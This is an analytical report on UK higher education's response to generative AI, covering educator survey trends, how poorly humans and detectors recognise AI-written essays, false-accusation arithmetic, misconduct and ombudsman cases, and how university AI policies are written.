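Coursera asked educators how confident they were that they could recognise AI text, but didn't test whether they could. The fall in confidence could therefore mean that educators have lost this skill, or that they have realised they were never very good at it.

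Coursera's own explanation for the fall in confidence is closer to a loss of skill. In the February release on FE News, Baker Stein said AI models were becoming more sophisticated and many educators were finding it harder to keep up. Educators probably also have more AI text to spot. In 2024, 38% of educators told Coursera they had received more AI-generated work in the past six months, according to FE News. Nelson, in *In the AI arms race teachers can use detection tools*, cites the fall in confidence as a reason to use AI detectors. Nelson is a product director at Turnitin, which sells an AI detector.

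Alternatively, many of the 42% may have been overconfident. A lecturer who suspects an essay because it reads too smoothly, then sees the student's handwritten notes and earlier drafts, will probably be less sure next time. To decide between the two explanations, researchers would need to give the same test to similar educators in both years. The next best evidence comes from separate tests of how well people recognise AI text.

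### Tests of human readers

The best-known British test took place before Coursera's 2024 survey. University of Reading researchers used ChatGPT, running GPT-4, to answer exam questions for several undergraduate psychology modules, and submitted the answers under fake student identities. Markers failed to detect 94% of the AI answers and gave them higher grades than real students' answers, according to the IET's *Exam markers unable to detect AI answers in university papers*.

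These markers didn't know they were being tested, so the result shows how rarely they flagged AI text in ordinary marking, not how well they would have done if asked to look for it. In most later tests, readers knew that AI might have written some of the texts and had to say which. This should be easier, but many still did little better than guessing.

In *Assessment of Large Language Model Performance on Medical School Essay-Style Concept Appraisal*, assessors judged whether students or Microsoft Copilot had written 68 answers to medical school questions, and identified 53% correctly. They recognised 56% of the students' answers and 45% of Copilot's. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of such tests, includes one in which 60 trainee teachers sorted school essays with 49.9% accuracy. In another, 17 people judging personal statements for medical school were right 56% of the time.

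Educators at Imperial College London did better in *Can educators distinguish between medical student and generative AI‐authored reflections?*, in which 28 of them each read four short pieces about clinical placements. On average, they correctly identified 2.7 of the four as written by a student or by AI, compared with 2 expected from guessing. Those given only AI-written pieces did worst, perhaps because they expected a mixture.

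Most of the university admissions officers in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) could tell AI text from human text to some extent. They rated 100 application essays, half of them written by AI, on a scale from "very likely human" to "very likely AI". On average, they rated the AI essays as more likely to be AI, but the ratings for AI and human essays overlapped. The ratings are therefore accurate enough to estimate whether AI use is common among applicants, but not to accuse an individual applicant of using it.

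Tests with newer models are more relevant to marking today. In *Confidence without consensus?*, eight urologists read 60 summaries of medical studies, 15 by people and 45 by three recent AI models. They recognised 49.3% of the AI summaries and 62.4% of the human ones, so they mistook more than a third of the human summaries for AI. Overall they were right about 53% of the time, but would have scored 75% by answering "AI" every time. Their accuracy also varied by model, and they recognised only 40% of Claude's summaries. The urologists weren't marking their own students' work, but they know this kind of writing well.

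Some people are far better at recognising AI-written text. The review also describes two readers of applications to a physical therapy course who recognised 97% and 99% of the AI-written statements. *Beyond Detection* (2026) describes an experiment in which five people who often used AI for writing judged whether 300 articles were AI-written, and their majority vote was wrong on only one.

A majority vote can be more accurate than any one voter. If five people are each right 90% of the time and err independently, their majority will be right about 99% of the time. A lecturer usually marks alone, without this advantage. Even so, the experiment suggests that people can learn to recognise AI text through practice. Many UK educators use AI heavily, so some may have this skill, but Coursera's survey can't show whether they are among the confident 26%.

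Markers have some advantages over readers in experiments. They may know how a student usually writes, and they can check whether a reference exists. In *Counterargument for Critical Thinking as Judged by AI and Humans* (2026), an expert picked out one of 36 student texts as largely AI-generated, and the student admitted it. Nobody knows how many others the expert missed. Lecturers are usually in the same position, because they get no feedback when they miss a case.

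The tests suggest that many educators were overconfident in 2024 about their ability to recognise AI-written work. Markers were already missing nearly all of GPT-4's answers by then. Recognising AI-written work may also have become harder since, but the tests used different texts and readers, so comparing them can't show by how much.

### How AI detectors work

Universities have become warier of AI detectors. Jisc (2025) said that the general mood had "shifted decisively away" from them, which left human judgement as the only way to check many assignments for AI use. But a high detector score can still trigger a misconduct investigation.

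Many detectors use a language model to measure how predictable an essay is. The model estimates how likely each word was, given the words before it. For example, "significant" is very likely to follow "the results were statistically". If most of the words are likely ones, the detector gives the essay a high AI score, because language models tend to choose likely words.

Developers can also train a detector to distinguish human essays from AI ones by using labelled examples of both. The detector may do less well on essays by an AI model that wasn't represented in those examples. Hao (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment*, tests this with GRE essays and treats retraining as part of running a detector.

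A false positive is a human-written text that the detector flags as AI, and a false negative is an AI text that it misses. Someone has to set the score at which a text is flagged. A lower threshold catches more AI text but also flags more students who wrote their own work.

Turnitin's score estimates how much of a submission AI produced, so 60% doesn't mean a 60% chance that the student cheated. According to *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), a detector's single score also doesn't distinguish text that AI wrote from text that it helped to improve. A student who asked ChatGPT to tidy up the grammar in their own essay could get a high score, even if their university allowed this.

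### A worked example

Suppose students submit 1,000 essays, 120 of which contain AI text, and a detector catches 80% of those 120 but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. These detection rates are illustrative.

The detector correctly flags 96 of the 120 essays that contain AI text (80%) and misses 24. It also wrongly flags 44 of the 880 essays that don't (5%). Of the 140 essays flagged, 44 (31%) contain no AI text. This share is much higher than the 5% false positive rate because essays without AI text far outnumber those with it.

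The table shows how the result changes with other assumptions. The detector catches 80% of the essays with AI text in every row.

| Essays with AI text, out of 1,000 | False positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flagged essays that are innocent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 5% | 96 | 44 | 31% |
| 120 | 1% | 96 | 9 | 8% |
| 30 | 5% | 24 | 49 | 67% |
| 30 | 1% | 24 | 10 | 29% |

The 120 matches the 12% of students who told HEPI that they had put AI text directly into assessed work. But the share of essays containing such text could be well below 12%, and then more of the flagged essays would have been wrongly flagged.

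An average false positive rate can also hide large differences between groups of students. Suppose that students writing in a second language wrote 200 of the 880 essays written without AI, and that the detector wrongly flags 15% of these but only 2% of the others. That is 30 false flags in the first group and about 14 in the second. The total is still 44, but second-language writers receive more than two-thirds of the false flags despite having written less than a quarter of these essays.

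Students also submit many essays during a degree. With a false positive rate of 1%, a student who hands in 20 would have an 18% chance of at least one false flag if the errors were independent. They probably aren't, because a detector that wrongly flags one essay because of the student's style is likely to flag others by the same student. False flags would then fall on fewer students, some of whom would receive several.

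### Measured error rates

Luckhurst (2026) reports in *Study finds detectors struggle to accurately identify amount of AI content* that the researcher Lucky Atamhenwan tested Turnitin on 81 essays, some written by people, some by AI and some by both. Turnitin didn't flag any of the fully human essays, but it was much worse at estimating how much AI text an essay contained. Its scores were often too high when AI had written 15% to 40% of the words, and consistently too low when AI had written 70% or more, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’*.

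A student who used AI for a few paragraphs could appear to have used it for half the essay. Atamhenwan, who also runs an AI company, concluded that universities should design assessments that don't need detectors.

Finding no false positives in a small sample doesn't mean the true rate is zero. Even if people had written all 81 essays, the result would be compatible with a true rate of nearly 4%. *AI detectors and the fairness gap*, by Do, mentions another study with no false positives among 160 genuine assignments, which is compatible with a rate of up to about 2%. Do runs an education technology company and argues that no single accuracy figure applies to all detectors.

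Other results are much worse. Aformeziem, in *Catching the wrong students*, cites an evaluation of several tools on 805 samples. The tools correctly identified 39.5% of unmodified AI text on average, and some misclassified half of the human text. If the detector in the worked example caught 39.5% of AI essays instead of 80%, it would flag about 47 essays correctly and 44 wrongly. In *Counterargument for Critical Thinking as Judged by AI and Humans*, the scores from two popular detectors, Grammarly's and ZeroGPT, differed by 26 points on average for the same text, and by almost 80 in one case, so whether a student is accused could depend on which detector the lecturer uses.

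In the most quoted study of second-language writers, Stanford University researchers ran 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, through seven detectors. On average the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of them as AI-written, but they were nearly always right about essays by American pupils. Do and Aformeziem both attribute the difference to predictability, since people writing in a second language tend to use a smaller vocabulary and plainer sentences. The study dates from 2023, so its 61% figure shouldn't be applied to the current version of Turnitin. But the explanation applies to any detector that relies on predictability, and international students make up 24% of students in the UK.

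An AI detector with a low false positive rate can still produce many false accusations. Turnitin reported a rate of about 1% when it launched its detector. Vanderbilt University in the US, which had put about 75,000 papers through Turnitin the year before, calculated that this could mean 750 false flags a year and turned the detector off.

In November 2026, the Office for Students said in *Making AI work for students* that AI detectors don't identify AI use consistently or reliably, and that universities usually can't establish conclusively whether a student has followed their AI policy. The University of Oxford says in *The question of AI detection* that it doesn't endorse any AI detector for academic decisions. Newcastle, Westminster and Southampton are not renewing their contracts with Turnitin, according to Times Higher Education's *More universities end Turnitin contracts as concerns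 mount* (2026). Turnitin checks for plagiarism as well as AI use, so AI detection may not be their main reason.

### What students expect and fear

Students are more confident than their lecturers that AI-written work will be detected. In YouGov's poll, 66% thought a university would probably detect work made entirely by AI, including 24% who thought this very likely, while 23% thought it would probably go undetected. The comparison with Coursera's 26% is rough, because YouGov asked about whole universities, including any software they use, and about the easiest kind of AI work to spot. But if the markers at the University of Reading are typical, many of the students who expect detection are wrong.

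This belief may discourage some cheating, but it also worries students who don't cheat. Stephenson and Armstrong report that one student told HEPI of a "constant worry" that their work would trigger a detector, although they had never used AI to write an assignment. Another avoided certain words in essays in case they looked like AI. A third said people with good literacy skills often get accused.

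These few written comments can't show how common the fear is. In the same survey, the share of students who said the risk of being accused of cheating made them less likely to use AI fell from 53% to 42% in a year. That answer covers deserved accusations as well as false ones, and a student who already avoids AI can't reduce the risk by using less of it.

Studiosity's poll found that 75% of students who use AI are stressed about false accusations, as are 81% of international students, according to a comment by Studiosity's Isabelle Bambury on Aformeziem's article. Studiosity presents its own service as an alternative to policing students, so it has an interest in a high figure.

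### Proven misconduct cases

Universities confirmed almost 7,000 cases of cheating with AI in 2023–24, according to a Guardian investigation. NDTV's *Nearly 7,000 UK University Students Caught Cheating Using AI* (2025) reports that the newspaper sent freedom of information requests to 155 universities and 131 replied. The confirmed cases amounted to 5.1 per 1,000 students, up from 1.6 the year before. Partial figures for 2024–25 suggested about 7.5, according to The Day After AI's *UK Universities See Surge in AI-Assisted Cheating, Cases Triple in One Year*.

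Newer figures cover only the Russell Group. DESIblitz reports that its universities penalised more than 2,000 undergraduates for misusing AI in 2024–25, up from about 700 the year before. Some universities expelled students.

The number of suspected AI cheating cases that universities report depends on how hard they look and what they count. At Queen Mary University of London, all 89 suspected cases in 2023–24 led to penalties, while Glasgow had imposed 78 penalties for 130 suspected cases, with some investigations still open. Other Russell Group universities reported only a handful of cases, according to Times Higher Education's *Student AI cheating cases soar at UK universities*. Students' honesty is unlikely to vary this much between similar universities.

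Most misuse probably never becomes a proven case. At 7.5 proven cases per 1,000 students a year, at most about 2% of students would have one during a three-year degree. In YouGov's poll, 15% of students had already used AI to create at least part of a graded piece of work, though some may have had permission.

Cases of ordinary plagiarism have been falling as AI cases rise. The Guardian's *Revealed* reports 15.2 plagiarism cases per 1,000 students in 2023–24 and an expected 8.5 the following year. On these early figures, the total for plagiarism and AI together would have fallen from about 20 to 16. Students may be cheating less, but some may have switched to AI text, which lecturers can't prove by finding the source as they can with copied work.

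### Complaints to the ombudsman

Students in England and Wales who think their university has treated them unfairly can complain to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA). *Sharing learning from complaints* reports that the OIA has received a "small but growing number" of complaints about AI and misconduct, but does not say how many it upheld.

The OIA received 4,234 complaints in 2025. About 5% of them, or roughly 210, concerned academic discipline, which covers plagiarism and other misconduct as well as AI cases. Of all the complaints it closed that year, the OIA upheld 2% in full and 5% in part, and settled another 13%. The percentages for AI cases may be different.

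The OIA published summaries of several AI cases in July 2025. In one, a university called an international student to a viva, an oral examination on their work, because Turnitin had flagged their coursework. The student got zero and appealed, arguing that too much time had passed to remember the work well and that they had thought Grammarly was allowed. OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* (2025) records the complaint as justified. Aformeziem adds that the university hadn't shown the student the evidence before the viva.

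In another case, a student whose first language wasn't English said they had used Google to find synonyms, and the panel recorded this as an admission of paraphrasing with AI. The OIA partly upheld the complaint. It found, among other things, that the university had never considered whether Turnitin might be less reliable for such students. A student with autism got zero for an essay, but the university cleared them when it reconsidered. The same software had flagged their earlier work, which also turned out to be their own.

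According to its summary, the OIA also rejected a complaint from a student who had admitted in a viva to using AI for their dissertation without declaring it. The OIA chose these cases for what universities could learn from them, so they don't show what proportion of accusations are false. A student whose complaint was upheld may still have used AI, since the OIA may have found only that the procedure was unfair.

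The OIA's *Casework note* says that the university must prove misconduct. Panels decide on the balance of probability, meaning whether misconduct is more likely than not. In the worked example, 69% of the flagged essays contained AI text, so a panel that relied on the flag alone could find all 140 students guilty and be wrong about 44 of them. Drafts, notes and a conversation about the essay can help the panel tell which students used AI.

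## How educators' confidence changed

In its February release on FE News, Coursera wrote that UK educators had become less confident in how higher education governs AI and in their own ability to handle it. The survey supports the second claim much better than the first. Educators became less sure of their skills and less enthusiastic about AI, but fewer of them thought the higher education system was unprepared for it.

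### Four kinds of confidence

Coursera asked whether respondents approve of AI in universities, feel skilled at using it, believe the system as a whole is prepared for it, and know of a policy on it at their own university. A lecturer could say yes to some of these and no to others. The table gives the percentage of UK respondents who agreed with each statement. A dash means that Coursera's UK releases give no figure for students.

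| Statement | Educators, 2024 | Educators, 2025 | Students, 2024 | Students, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI has a positive impact on higher education | 85% | 69% | 67% | 85% |
| AI has improved the quality of higher education | 72% | 58% | 44% | 68% |
| My colleagues and I have the right skills to use AI | 37% | 27% | – | – |
| The higher education system is unprepared for AI | 62% | 46% | 52% | 47% |
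| Without regulation, AI will undermine the credibility of degrees | 74% | 55% | 68% | 55% |
| My university has a policy on AI | 48% | 30% | – | – |

The first two rows measure approval, and most educators still approved of AI in 2025. But only 3% said that AI neither had nor could have a negative impact, so at least 66% must have thought its impact was positive but still seen actual or possible harm.

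The question about skills covers colleagues as well as the person answering. Someone who learned a lot about AI during the year but saw their colleagues struggle might have said yes in 2024 and no in 2025. Part of the 10-point fall could therefore reflect lower opinions of colleagues' skills.

Educators became more confident in the system, with fewer calling it unprepared. The other 54% did not necessarily think it was prepared, since some may have had no opinion. The fall from 74% to 55% on the credibility of degrees is harder to interpret. Educators may have become less worried about AI, decided that universities now regulate it well enough, or concluded that regulation wouldn't help. In its December release on FE News, Coursera took the change as a sign that people increasingly accept AI as compatible with academic integrity, which fits the first two explanations but not the third.

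The last row is about knowledge more than confidence, because a lecturer who has never seen a policy may still trust their university to handle AI sensibly.

### Decline and progress in the same release

Coursera's February release has "educator confidence slips" in its title and a later heading about UK universities making progress on readiness and governance. The two claims rest on different questions. Educators had lost confidence in AI, in their own and their colleagues' skills, and in their ability to detect AI-written work, but had gained confidence in the system.

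Coursera has little evidence that confidence in governance fell. In December, the only evidence it cited was a drop in the share of educators who said their university had a policy. Its February release left out the 2024 figure for that question, so it showed no decline in any governance figure.

In the same FE News release, Coursera wrote that educators in the other four countries felt more unprepared for AI than UK educators did. It based this on the share of educators and students who thought the system was unprepared, which was 46% in the UK and averaged 56% across the five countries. Both percentages include students, and they measure views of the system rather than how prepared educators themselves feel. The figure for UK educators alone is also 46%, but the release has no separate figure for educators in the other countries.

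### What the pooled figures hide

In the February release, the figures for preparedness (down from 55% to 46%) and degrees (down from 70% to 55%) combine the answers of educators and students.

The 2024 sample had 1,000 students and 501 educators, so students' answers had about twice the weight of educators' in the combined averages. For preparedness, 52% of students and 62% of educators average to 55%. For degrees, 68% and 74% average to 70%. In 2025 the two groups gave almost identical answers to both questions, so the ratio of students to educators had little effect on the averages.

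The share who called the system unprepared fell 9 points overall, with falls of 16 points among educators and 5 among students. If about 425 UK students took part in 2025, the margin of error on the students' change is about 6 points, so their 5-point fall could be due to chance. The pooled figure on degrees fell 15 points, with falls of 19 among educators and 13 among students. The release, whose title mentions educators' falling confidence, therefore made the improvement among educators look smaller by pooling them with students.

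Coursera did publish separate approval figures for students and educators, and pooling those would have hidden even more. The combined share who thought AI had a positive impact rose only slightly, from about 73% in 2024 to 77% in 2025, while students' approval rose by 18 points and educators' fell by 16.

### Students and educators changed places

On every question that both groups answered in both years, students and educators were closer together in 2025 than in 2024, but students had replaced educators as the group keener on AI. Educators' approval went from 18 points higher than students' to 16 points lower. On whether AI had improved quality, educators went from 28 points ahead to 10 points behind. The gap on preparedness shrank from 10 points to 1, and the gap on degrees disappeared. Coursera still described the results in December as a "widening sentiment gap" between students and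 staff, and FE News ran the release under a headline about a widening divide.

Song (2026), of the University of Manchester, surveyed staff and students at one institution and also found that students were more positive about what they could gain from AI. Students mainly used it to improve their language and produce text. Staff expertise varied so much that many would have found it difficult to recognise educationally appropriate uses of AI, or to judge how far their students were using it in those ways. This was a single survey, so it can't show whether staff had become less positive.

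Students and lecturers also see different effects of AI. A student who asks ChatGPT to explain a theory benefits at once, and the lecturer never hears about it. According to HEPI's *Ethical AI in higher education*, staff tend to focus on enforcing policy and spotting misuse, while students worry about accidentally crossing unclear ethical lines. A comment article in Times Higher Education cites a study in which 57% of students said they hid their AI use even when they believed it was legitimate. Lecturers will mostly notice suspicious uses if students hide the harmless ones.

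Students have doubts too. The Office for Students and Advance HE, a charity that works with universities on teaching, spoke to nearly 100 students in 2026. Some felt pressure to use AI to save time or get a good grade, even when they weren't confident it would help them learn. Many worried about cognitive offloading, which means relying on AI to do their thinking for them.

### More use, and more AI text to mark

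Educators may have become less enthusiastic about AI because they know it better. The share who used it all the time rose from 21% to 33%. Times Higher Education reported that another 48% used it often in 2024. That share fell to about 35%, so the combined share barely changed.

Heavier use can't explain the whole 16-point fall in approval. Even if the extra 12% who now used AI constantly had all approved of it in 2024, and constant use had turned every one of them against it, approval would have fallen by only 12 points. The real effect is probably much smaller, since some people who use AI all the time presumably like it. Coursera's releases don't compare the answers of heavy and light users, which would help test this.

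The fall in confidence about skills is easier to reconcile with heavier use of AI. In 2025, 33% of educators used AI all the time and 27% thought they and their colleagues had the right skills, so at least 6% used it all the time but didn't think they and their colleagues had those skills. Educators' most common uses were drafting emails and other messages to students, planning classes and marking exams. A lecturer could use AI for all three every day and still not know how to set an assignment that ChatGPT can't complete.

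Some staff dislike what AI does to their work. Jisc's *Staff perceptions of AI 2025* (2025) describes conversations with 462 teaching staff at colleges and universities. Many felt a loss of craft as AI took over designing materials and writing feedback. Some feared for their jobs, and others objected to bias in AI's output or to its environmental impact. Staff also described a tension between using AI in their jobs and telling students not to use it. These conversations help explain how someone could use AI more and approve of it less. However, Jisc doesn't say how many people raised each concern, or whether more did so than the year before.

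Two of Coursera's results make it less likely that educators were also put off AI by marking more AI-written essays, although HEPI's surveys suggest that there were more of them. Educators' estimate of the share of study tasks that students complete with AI rose only from 43% to 46%, so they don't seem to have noticed a surge. They also became less worried about the credibility of degrees, and we would expect the opposite if they kept finding AI-written essays in their marking.

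Changes to assessment could explain how these answers fit together. The Office for Students reports that some institutions have made more use of closed-book exams and presentations. A lecturer whose module now ends with an exam might be tired of AI-written coursework and still feel that the degree is safe. But the same research found that students could often use AI to complete unsupervised assessments to a high standard, so this explanation can't apply everywhere.

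Lecturers may also suspect more AI use than there is. pressetext's *Studenten nutzen KI nur selten zum Betrügen*, from November 2026, reports that research at the University of Manchester and the University of the Basque Country found that many lecturers think students use AI much more intensively than they do. Cawley's TechRadar article *'We need to move beyond a climate of suspicion'* (2026), apparently about the same research, describes major gaps between how students and lecturers see AI. Suspicion doesn't explain the change in Coursera's figures, though it could well make lecturers dislike AI. Educators overestimated students' use by 19 points in 2024, when they were enthusiastic, and had stopped overestimating it by 2025.

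### Faster models and too little training

Baker Stein says many educators can't keep up with improving AI models, which could explain the fall in confidence about skills. A lecturer who knew as much about AI in October 2025 as a year earlier could feel less competent because there was more to know. But this doesn't explain why fewer educators thought the system was unprepared, since universities had to keep up with the same models.

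Training in AI was scarce. Jisc's *2024/5 UK higher education teaching staff digital experience insights survey findings* covers 1,765 staff surveyed between October 2024 and June 2025. Of these, 37% used AI in their teaching, up from 24% a year earlier, but only 23% reported that training in AI was available. The percentages may not hold for the whole country, because the staff came from 22 organisations, about 7% of the UK's higher education providers, and one organisation supplied 274 of the responses.

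A separate Jisc survey of leaders in 2025 found that 37% of higher education institutions had delivered staff development on AI. Staff told Jisc that they often had no time to use the support that existed, and most had taught themselves. Times Higher Education's *Students ‘confused about assessment purpose’ in age of AI* (2026) reports interviews with early career academics at UK universities, who felt unsupported in working with students who use AI. They said AI had worsened existing problems with confidence and uneven support.

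Scarce training helps explain why few educators feel skilled. It could also explain why fewer feel skilled than in 2024 if training became scarcer or the need for it grew. The rise in the use of AI for teaching suggests that the need grew. But a lack of training doesn't by itself turn people against AI. Only 34% of university students in Jisc's 2025/26 survey said they had received training in using AI appropriately and effectively, yet students' approval in Coursera's survey had risen sharply.

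Students rate staff skills somewhat more favourably than staff do. In HEPI's December 2025 survey, 48% of students felt that their teaching staff were helping them develop AI skills for their careers. But a student might say yes because of one good lecturer, while Coursera asked educators to judge their colleagues as well as themselves.

### Which educators answered

The educators Coursera surveyed use AI much more than other samples of university staff. In 2025, 68% used it often or always in their work, compared with 37% in Jisc's survey who used it in their teaching. Work covers more than teaching, which may explain some of the difference. The comment article in Times Higher Education also cites a 2025 survey in which 41% of UK and European academics had never used generative AI. If the same share of UK academics had never used it, at most 59% could have used it often or always.

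An online panel probably attracts staff who are comfortable with technology, so 69% may overestimate how many UK educators approve of AI. That bias wouldn't cause a fall if it were the same in both years, but a change in who answered could. If approval fell only because Censuswide surveyed more sceptics in 2025, more educators should also have said that the system was unprepared and that they worried about degrees, but fewer said either.

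Educators agreed less with all six statements in the table, both the positive statements about AI and the negative ones, with drops of 10 to 19 points. Their confidence in detection fell by a similar amount. One possible reason is that the 2024 sample included more people who agree with almost anything. The next table shows the 2024 results without them, assuming they made up 10% or 20% of educators that year and none in 2025.

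| Statement | 2024, as published | 2024, without 10% | 2024, without 20% | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI has a positive impact | 85% | 83% | 81% | 69% |
| AI has improved quality | 72% | 69% | 65% | 58% |
| We have the right skills | 37% | 30% | 21% | 27% |
| The system is unprepared | 62% | 58% | 53% | 46% |
| Unregulated AI will undermine degrees | 74% | 71% | 68% | 55% |

If 10% of respondents are removed, the fall in skills shrinks to 3 points, which could easily be chance. If 20% are removed, the fall in skills becomes a rise, and the improvement in preparedness is only slightly larger than the margin of error. The fall in approval remains at 12 points. The 20% figure is a deliberately pessimistic assumption, since the Pew Research Center found that even among the youngest opt-in respondents, about 10% said yes to nearly everything.

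The 2025 questionnaire may also have added a neutral or "don't know" option, which would have reduced agreement with every statement. But this can't be the main reason educators' approval fell, unless only educators got the new option. Students probably got the same version, and many more of them agreed that AI had a positive impact and had improved quality.

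## University AI policies: how many exist and what they require

In February, Coursera said that 30% of UK universities have an AI policy. That figure is the share of educators who said their university had one, down from 48% in 2024. The result would be the same if every UK university had a policy but 70% of staff didn't know about it.

### Why fewer educators might report a policy

The share of educators who say their university has an AI policy can fall even as policies become more common, if fewer educators know about them. Suppose that in 2024, 60% of educators worked at universities with a policy, and 80% of those educators knew about it. Then 48% of all educators would have said their university had one. If 90% worked at such universities a year later but only a third of them knew about the policy, the figure would have dropped to 30%.

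Awareness is unlikely to have fallen that quickly. Educators may also disagree about what counts as a policy. Some universities have only added a paragraph on AI to their misconduct rules, and some leave the details to whoever runs each module. A lecturer who decides how students can use AI in her own module might reasonably say that her university has no policy. A change in the mix of educators may also have contributed.

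Coursera could have learned more by asking educators to name their university. Two lecturers at the same university should agree on whether it has an AI policy. If they don't, one of them has probably missed the policy or doesn't consider it a policy.

In YouGov's poll in summer 2025, only 2% of students said their university had issued no guidance on AI. Guidance is a looser term than policy, and some of the other students may not have known whether any existed. Still, it's hard to see how 70% of universities could lack a policy when so few students reported a lack of guidance. In July 2025, three months before Coursera's second survey, HEPI's *It's time we moved the generative AI conversation on* (2025) said that most universities already had institutional policies.

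### Counting the policies themselves

For *What UK university AI policies actually do*, Illingworth (2026) searched for the AI policy of each of the 163 UK institutions that have the power to award degrees. He ran the search on 16 February 2026, using scripts written by an AI coding agent, and looked for policies that a student, parent or applicant could find through a search engine without logging in. He found policies for 96 institutions (59%).

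Some of the other 67 institutions may also have a policy. Illingworth found nothing public for 28 of them. He had web addresses for the other 39, but the pages he retrieved contained no AI policy, in some cases because the university had moved or removed it. If all 39 still had a policy somewhere, the share of universities with one would be 83%. Some of the 28 may also keep a policy on an internal site. The 59% is therefore closer to a minimum than to an estimate of how many universities have a policy.

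Small specialist institutions, such as conservatoires and arts universities, account for much of the shortfall. Only 18% of them had a public policy, compared with 75% of the Russell Group, 69% of universities founded since 1992 and 68% of the remaining older ones. Without the specialists, the overall share rises to about 69%. If the share was the same in October 2025, and educators were spread evenly across these universities, then fewer than half of the educators whose university had a public policy told Coursera it had one.

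Nobody has published a matching count for 2024, so the increase in policies is an assumption, though a safe one. Coursera's figures fit better with staff not knowing about policies, or not recognising them as policies, than with universities withdrawing them on a large scale.

### Educational language and disciplinary rules

Illingworth counted how often the 96 policies used 34 terms associated with detection and punishment, such as "misconduct" and "penalty", and 43 associated with education and support, such as "critical thinking". He scored each policy by the share of these matches that were detection terms, so a policy with 10 detection words and 40 education words would score 0.2. The average was 0.215. He classed 83 policies (86%) as mainly educational, nine as balanced and four as mainly about detection.

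Counting words this way makes policies look more educational than they are, because universities use words like "learning" and "guidance" whatever they are writing about. Those two words appeared 1,245 times in total, more than the four most common detection words combined.

Illingworth then read 19 policies in full, chosen to cover every type of institution and a wide range of scores. He coded each paragraph using 31 codes, which recorded, for example, whether a university said it trusted its students or had involved them in writing the policy. He judged five policies genuinely educational, two balanced, and eight built around detection and discipline. He judged that the other four used educational language to present what were really rules for students to comply with.

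All twelve of those policies had counted as educational based on their vocabulary. The 86% therefore falls to 74%, even if every policy he didn't read closely is as educational as its wording suggests. The true figure is probably lower, but 19 policies chosen for variety can't show by how much.

The University of Southampton's score of 0.081 was among the most educational. The university opens its policy with the aim of producing "critically digitally literate" graduates, then lists acceptable and unacceptable uses of AI and threatens disciplinary action. Loughborough University asks students to save AI's output, write an acknowledgement, describe how they used AI and reference it. Illingworth calls this an audit trail for misconduct investigations. The University of Liverpool tells students that someone who refuses to declare how they used AI may be trying to hide that the work isn't their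 own.

Illingworth learned more from where a university published its policy than from the policy's wording. Seven of the 19 policies were part of the university's misconduct rules, and he judged six of those to be built around detection. In every case he examined, the misconduct rules were older than the AI guidance, so staff had added AI to a document written to deal with plagiarism.

Illingworth coded all 19 policies himself, and another reader might have sorted some of them differently. Students also learn from Loughborough's four steps to cite their tools, and saved drafts can protect them if a detector wrongly flags their work. Illingworth counts Canterbury Christ Church University among his four models of good practice, although it bans AI in assessed work. His categories therefore depend partly on whether a university explains its rules and sounds as if it trusts students. A student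 may care more about what the rules allow. Illingworth has published the policies, the codes and his decisions, so others can check them.

A university's actual AI policy can be hard to find. Illingworth also presents Durham University as a model, praising a document of more than 9,000 words that separates misconduct from merely unwise uses of AI and tells staff not to require students to use it. According to an endnote, the document covers only courses that Durham validates with the Church of England and theological colleges. Durham keeps its other AI guidance on an internal site.

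### Declarations, vivas and admissions

Wonkhe's *AI policies (and related misconduct policies) across the UK* (2026) draws on the misconduct procedures of all 140 UK universities. Wonkhe found that universities increasingly rely on vivas, students' declarations of how they used AI, and students' own admissions. It also found fewer safeguards for students than their unions might expect.

AI detectors are unreliable, so universities need other evidence. All of it depends on what students say, which carries its own risks. In one of the ombudsman's cases, a panel treated a student's remark about looking up synonyms on Google as an admission of using AI.

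A poor performance in a viva is weak evidence too. In Wonkhe's survey, 38% of students said that they would need to look at their sources again to explain some of the work they hand in, and AI use ranked well below the strongest predictors of this. Many students who wrote their own essays might therefore struggle to explain them months later, and a panel that treats hesitation as proof would punish some of them.

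Requiring students to declare whether they used AI causes different problems. A postgraduate told Wonkhe's researchers that one tutor encouraged students to use AI as a guide, another told them not to use it, and the university then asked them to declare that they hadn't. A languages student avoided AI partly because declaring it might affect how lecturers marked the work. Wonkhe concludes that declarations penalise honest students and catch none of the heavy users. These interviews give some support to the claim about honest students, but Wonkhe didn't compare declarations with students' actual AI use, and elsewhere it says only that heavy users are "presumably" the least honest.

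The rules can be hard to follow even for students who try. When one student asked her department what she could use AI for, it told her to ask the academic integrity lead, who also ran the module. He told her to ask the academic integrity lead, even though that was his own role. She gave up and stayed awake all night doing the assignment without AI. Many universities require students to submit their "own work", which students in the study understood in at least five ways. Some thought the ideas had to be theirs, while others thought the wording did.

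The Office for Students also found that students are often unsure whether and how they can use AI in assessed work, even though many institutions have introduced policies. This confusion may affect poorer students most. In a further analysis of its survey, Wonkhe (2026) reports that 85% of students from lower occupational backgrounds consider the assignment guidelines when deciding how to use AI, compared with 61% of those from professional and managerial backgrounds. The first group is also nearly twice as likely to consider the risk of detection.

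Universities have given students more rules than practical support. In HEPI's December 2025 survey, 38% of students said their institution provided them with AI tools, and 36% felt encouraged to use AI. Like the educators' 30%, the 38% partly measures awareness, since some students may have access to a tool through their university account without realising it.

### What the regulator found and recommends

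McVitty (2026) reports in *OfS and Advance HE assess the state of the sector* that the government promised in a policy paper to support the Office for Students in assessing how AI affects the integrity of degrees. The regulator and Advance HE carried out the research between June and September 2026, mainly through round tables, workshops and interviews. More than 300 people took part, including 91 students or student representatives. The participants came from at least 127 institutions, most of them in England.

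The Office for Students and Advance HE found that individual staff members and departments were behind most of the innovation with AI. Anglia Ruskin University was an exception, with an AI oversight group and an online hub for the whole institution. Elsewhere there were big gaps in institutions' overall approach to AI, including in assessment. Educators at a university with these gaps could easily use AI a lot and still tell Coursera that they had no policy. The study can show what universities are doing and what worries people, but not how common any of it is.

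The regulator, the Office for Students, mainly advises universities on secure assessments, such as exams and presentations held under conditions that prevent students from using AI. It says secure approaches "will often be the most effective". It also says that assessments in which students use AI will often be good, provided universities design them carefully enough to test the right knowledge and skills.

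The headline of Times Higher Education's *OfS pushes in-person exams to ‘protect sector’s reputation’* (2026) mentions only exams, but the regulator also suggests presentations, performances and practical assessments.

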